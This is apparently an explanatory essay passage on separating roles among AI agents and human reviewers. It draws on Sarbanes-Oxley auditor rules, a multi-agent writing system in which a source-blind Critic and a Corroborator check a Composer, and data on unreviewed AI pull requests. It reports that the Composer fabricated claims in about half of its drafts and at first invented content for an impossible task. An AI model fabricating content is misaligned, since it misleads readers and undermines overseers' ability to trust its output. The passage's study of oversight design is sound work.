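US law separates the same roles in accounting. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits a firm that audits a public company from also keeping that company's books, which would leave it auditing its own work. The auditor can still point out an error and propose a correction, but the company decides whether to make it and remains responsible for its accounts. This resembles the permission level at which a critic proposes a change and someone else accepts it. The comparison is imperfect because the law also addresses a financial conflict. An accounting firm that earns large fees from a client for other work has a reason to avoid upsetting it with a harsh audit. A language model earns no fees, so the reasons to separate its roles are self-attribution bias, shared blind spots and the need for a clear record.

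### A critic that cannot see the sources

*Artificial Organisations* applies this idea to a system of AI agents that write documents. The Composer writes a draft from a set of sources, and the Corroborator checks the draft's claims against them. If the sources support the claims, the Critic judges whether the draft is clear, coherent and complete. If the draft fails either check, it goes back to the Composer with comments.

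The Critic cannot rewrite the draft. It also cannot read the sources, because an agent that knows the evidence exists may accept a claim that the text doesn't support well enough for an ordinary reader. The system enforces this second limit by giving the Critic no tool for opening the sources, rather than by telling it to ignore them, so the Critic can't break the rule as a human reviewer could.

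This arrangement gives some protection against unannounced changes. The Corroborator checks every new draft, so it can catch a false claim that the Composer adds while fixing something else. It is less likely to catch the removal of a true and important point, since the remaining claims could all be accurate. The Critic might detect the gap, but only if the task description or the rest of the draft made it obvious.

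Over 474 small writing tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 percent of the drafts as containing fabrication. The system completed 69 percent of the tasks, taking 4.3 rounds on average for those it completed. One task was impossible with the available sources. The Composer first tried to invent the missing content, but after five rounds it refused and suggested alternatives.

The paper also reports that quality scores rose by 79 percent between the first draft and the accepted one. This is weak evidence that the drafts improved, because the system accepts a draft only when the Critic scores it high enough, typically above 85. All the agents ran on models from one family, Claude 4.5, so they could share blind spots. The paper presents its results as observations from a working system, with no comparison group in which the Critic could edit drafts or read the sources.

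### When separate approval is only a formality

Separating AI agents can be cheap. A completed task in *Artificial Organisations* cost an average of 29 cents. Requiring human approval is a greater burden because people have limited time. A slowdown of 5 or 6 percent, as in Meta's first trial, adds up quickly in a company where programmers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. For small, low-risk fixes, the delay may do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent.

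A separate approver also helps only if they check the work. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents, examined 230 merged pull requests by AI agents from May and June 2026. The projects belonged to organizations or had at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. For 44.3 percent of the pull requests, GitHub showed no review by a person other than the author. The sample is small, and someone may have read the code without leaving a review, though a person can also click "approve" without reading anything.

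An approval of this kind can be worse than none. Everyone else takes it as a sign that a person has checked the change, so they may look less carefully. It also makes the approver responsible for code they may not understand. Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate work to a model may lack the time or expertise to review it.

One response is to ask for fewer approvals and take each one more seriously. GitHub's file limits allow this, as does Anthropic's practice of setting the number of human approvers according to risk. A company could also test its approvers by adding known faults to a few proposed fixes and counting how many they catch before the code goes any further. Meta could have used this test to answer the main question its trials left open, which is whether the reviewers who spent longer on the fixes also stopped more of the bad ones.
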